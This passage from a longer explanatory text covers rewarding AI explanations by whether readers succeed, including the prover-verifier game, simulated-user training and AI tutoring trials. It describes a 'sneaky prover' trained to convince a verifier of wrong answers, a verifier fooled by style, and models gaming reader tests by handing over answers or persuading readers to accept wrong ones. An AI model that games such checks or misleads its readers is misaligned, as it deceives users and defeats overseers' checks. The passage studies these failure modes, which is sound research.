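A reward model trained only on the filtered pairs would learn little about such disagreements, but it would still score every proposal. The experts' agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The same filters would probably keep pairs of condolence letters in which one has the father's name wrong, and discard most pairs that differ only in tone.

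## Explanations scored by whether the reader succeeds

Readers who disagree about the tone of an explanation can still test whether it worked. For example, a developer could ask someone who has read an explanation of compound interest how much £1,000 will grow to in two years at 10 per cent. The correct answer is £1,210, whether or not the reader liked the prose. The developer could reward a model when its reader can answer a question, spot an error or complete a task. This corresponds to feedback from the person who eats the cake in Silver and Sutton's example.

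### What training for correct answers did to legibility

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics. They called a solution legible if people could tell whether it was right.

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding it only for correct answers, an approach DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions became harder to read. It began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

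Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell whether the original model's solutions were correct, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. The decline was steepest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

### A game between provers and a verifier

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human reader. The large model, the prover, plays two roles. As the helpful prover it should convince the verifier of right answers, and as the sneaky prover it should convince it of wrong ones. Each round has two phases:

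1. **Verifier.** The small model learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from both roles in earlier rounds.
2. **Prover.** Reinforcement learning trains the large model in both roles against the new verifier.

Both models then start again from their original state. Only the verifier's examples change, because they now include the latest tricks.

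The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch of solutions. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. With invented scores, the rewards look like this:

| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +3 | +3 | −3 |
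| Wrong but convincing | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a right answer that the verifier can't follow. A version of the reward that put correctness first worked less well. The two prover roles developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the arithmetic.

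The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to a question about a father's age ended with "385 dollars". This resembles the language drift in the picture game, where the speaker and listener understood each other but people couldn't understand them. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have made the game work in both cases.

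The main test with people used 75 contractors and nearly 16,000 judgements. Over the training rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. The reward used no human judgements, so learning to write for a small model also helped people judge the solutions, at least in school mathematics.

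The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late solution it divided 1,150 square feet of wall by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and concluded that the painters needed four gallons of paint instead of three. People seemed to catch fewer such mistakes in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have caught fewer because they had grown tired.

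### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness: about 60 per cent compared with about 80 per cent, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax" and suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation.

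Kim and Lee tested that idea with small models. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right and the translator 56.9 per cent, while a prover trained in the ordinary way got 22.3 per cent. Part of that gap may be because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

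A translation also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer. That is fine for a student who wants a proof, but not for someone trying to find out what the solver was doing.

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody can label which solutions are wrong to train the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on such problems would also write more legibly about problems without known answers, but they did not test this.

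### Practising on simulated users

A verifier only reads, but a user also asks for things, often vaguely, and changes her mind. In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues at Meta also trained models on conversations with simulated users of coding assistants.

They built the simulator from records of real people working with such assistants. A language model received the start of a real conversation and wrote the user's next message. Another model compared it with the person's own message, and the researchers used its comments to improve the simulator's instructions. They also derived user profiles from the records, covering traits such as expertise, vagueness and readiness to object, and kept only combinations that occurred among real users.

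The simulator then turned programming tasks into conversations. It had access to the solution and the tests but had to reveal the requirements gradually, as a user might. The researchers kept a conversation only if it seemed realistic and did not reveal the solution or the tests. To ensure the right difficulty, they also required the model they wanted to train to score at most 40 per cent on the task and a stronger model to score at least 70 per cent.

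During training, the model wrote only the last reply in a fixed conversation, and its reward came from running its code on the task's tests. So it learned to understand the user, but the reward didn't depend on whether the user understood the model. It also couldn't learn to ask better questions earlier in the conversation.

The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The first two columns of results use the same programming problems, with the requirements given all at once in the first and over several messages in the second. The third column shows success at repairing real software for a simulated user, and the last shows how much that user had to correct the model.

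| Model | Training | All at once | Over several messages | Repairs | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | None | 36.8% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 3.78 |
| | Original tasks | 37.1% | 36.7% | 17.0% | 6.73 |
| | Conversations | 42.8% | 43.2% | 20.6% | 6.58 |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | None | 60.9% | 37.2% | 34.9% | 2.91 |
| | Original tasks | 61.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% | 2.40 |
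| | Conversations | 60.8% | 50.6% | 38.5% | 3.44 |

Practice in conversation clearly helped the models follow requirements that arrived piece by piece, but the simulated users had to correct the trained models more than the untrained ones. A model can finish more tasks without becoming easier to work with. Longer sessions may explain some of the extra corrections, since a model that keeps working gives its user more to correct.

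The tests mattered more than the realism of the simulator. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned users with one fixed set of instructions, the smaller model's score over several messages fell only from 43.2 to 42.7 per cent, although the model became less reliable at repairs. When a language model, rather than the tests, judged the solutions during data preparation, the score fell to 34.4 per cent.

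It is unclear how closely these users resemble real ones, because a language model judged the resemblance and the final tests also used simulated users. Li and colleagues cite research showing that language models playing users tend to be unusually cooperative and well organised, and that better assistants can make worse simulators. Unlike the small verifier, which had real limitations, a model playing a student would already know how compound interest works, so its success would be weak evidence that the explanation was good.

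### Three trials with real students

Real learners don't have to pretend not to know something. Three trials published in 2026 compared students who were given an AI tutor with students who were not. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between students.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the classes. For eight weeks, the teachers of those classes used Gemini in half their lessons, with students working in pairs. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

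The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, and stronger students gained more. Google was testing its own product, but it calls the teachers, who planned the lessons and led the discussions, as essential as Gemini.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The researchers randomly chose year groups whose weaker students would practise mathematics on the learning website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other year groups kept their usual remedial lessons. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the website without the tutor.

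A typical student in the trial wrote to Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the quality of Khanmigo's explanations.

In the third trial, students did worse with AI assistance. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 students at the University of Maryland, where half of 30 instructors added an assistant based on GPT-4o to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

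Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, doubts that the assistant caused the fall in grades, because only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever used it. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations. If the whole loss came from students who used the assistant, their grades must have fallen by an average of 0.29 / 0.15, or nearly two standard deviations. That is hard to believe, since about 40 per cent of them used it only once. The instructors also set the grades themselves, and with 30 instructors, a few strict markers could shift the average. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them directly.

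Other university results show the opposite effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised handwritten exams. A tutor's effect evidently depends on who uses it, how often and what the teacher does with it, so a result from one school is a poor predictor of results at another.

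### Why learning is a slow and noisy reward

All of these trials measured something closer to real communication than a rating does, but they would be extremely slow as a source of reward. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates had required an eight-week wait for test results, as in Sierra Leone, training would have taken about 1,600 years.

The results are also noisy, because students' scores differ from each other far more than a few weeks of tutoring changes them. With an effect of 0.26 standard deviations and normally distributed scores, a random student from the Gemini classes would outscore a random student from the other classes only 57 per cent of the time. By comparison, the raters in OpenAI's summary experiment picked the better summary about 84 per cent of the time, if a simple estimate from their agreement rate is right. A single explanation has a much smaller effect than eight weeks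 of lessons.

Random noise averages out only with enough students, and even two whole tutoring systems are hard to tell apart. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor, and compared their gains on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. It found AI and human tutoring equivalent, but it defined equivalence as a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations, which is almost as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

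A developer could ask the reader a short question right after each explanation, which takes minutes instead of weeks. Or they could collect many test results once and train a reward model to predict them. The policy would then train against predictions of learning, and could exploit the reward model's errors as it does when the reward model predicts preferences.

### When passing the test is not understanding

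A quick question also makes cheating easier. Suppose 30 of 100 readers can work out the £1,210 before reading anything. One explanation gives only the answer, and afterwards 95 readers get that question right, but still only 30 are right when the numbers change. Another explains that the sum grows by a tenth each year, and afterwards 80 get the original question right and 70 get the new one right. Rewarding success on the original question favours the explanation that gives only the answer.

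The remedy is to test readers without the model's help, on questions it didn't see when it wrote the explanation. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave only guidance avoided this harm. A higher score while help is available therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has learned more.

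Delaying the test helps to separate learning from short-term memory. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, researchers gave more than 6,000 students one of two mathematics topics to practise, some with an AI tutor, and tested them a week later on both practised and unpractised material. But every such safeguard delays the reward, and a model may still neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

Asking readers whether they understood an explanation is no substitute for testing them, because they may feel they understand more than they do. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports on a comparison of 26,000 Chinese students in which those who used AI for homework did worse in exams. The researchers suspect that AI gave them "a deceptive sense of fluency". The students chose whether to use AI, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

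Readers can also give the right answer because they trust the writer. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and readers judge its answers before and after training has made it more persuasive:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 85% |
| Correct verdicts on the model's usual answers | 69% | 87% |
| Correct verdicts when half the answers are wrong | 65% | 55% |

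The readers now accept almost everything, which makes them look like much better judges on the model's usual answers, but the difference between the first two rows has shrunk from 30 points to 10. That difference is the J from the section on faulty checkers, with the reader as the checker. Kirchner and colleagues avoided the problem by showing their contractors equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A sneaky prover can supply convincing wrong solutions, as an opponent does in a debate.

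Another safeguard is to test readers with conflicting interests. A landlord and a tenant could each read a summary of their lease and then say who has to pay for a broken boiler. If the model is rewarded only when both give the answer in the lease, it can't succeed by telling each of them what they hope to hear. The test would not catch a misunderstanding of the lease that its author shares, and somebody still has to read the lease to write the answer key.

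### Talk that has no task

These methods suit instructions, summaries, lessons and warnings, whose readers need to know or do something afterwards. A joke doesn't prepare its reader for a task, although a developer could record whether people laugh. A developer could also measure whether an apology leads the injured person to forgive the writer, but rewarding forgiveness would teach a model to win it even for writers who don't deserve it.

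Comfort has measurable effects too. The French trial of condolence letters measured relatives' symptoms, and its results are a good reason to reconsider the letter it tested. But symptoms would be a strange reward for condolences in general, because people also write to honour the dead and acknowledge the loss, and a letter can do both without changing anyone's symptoms.
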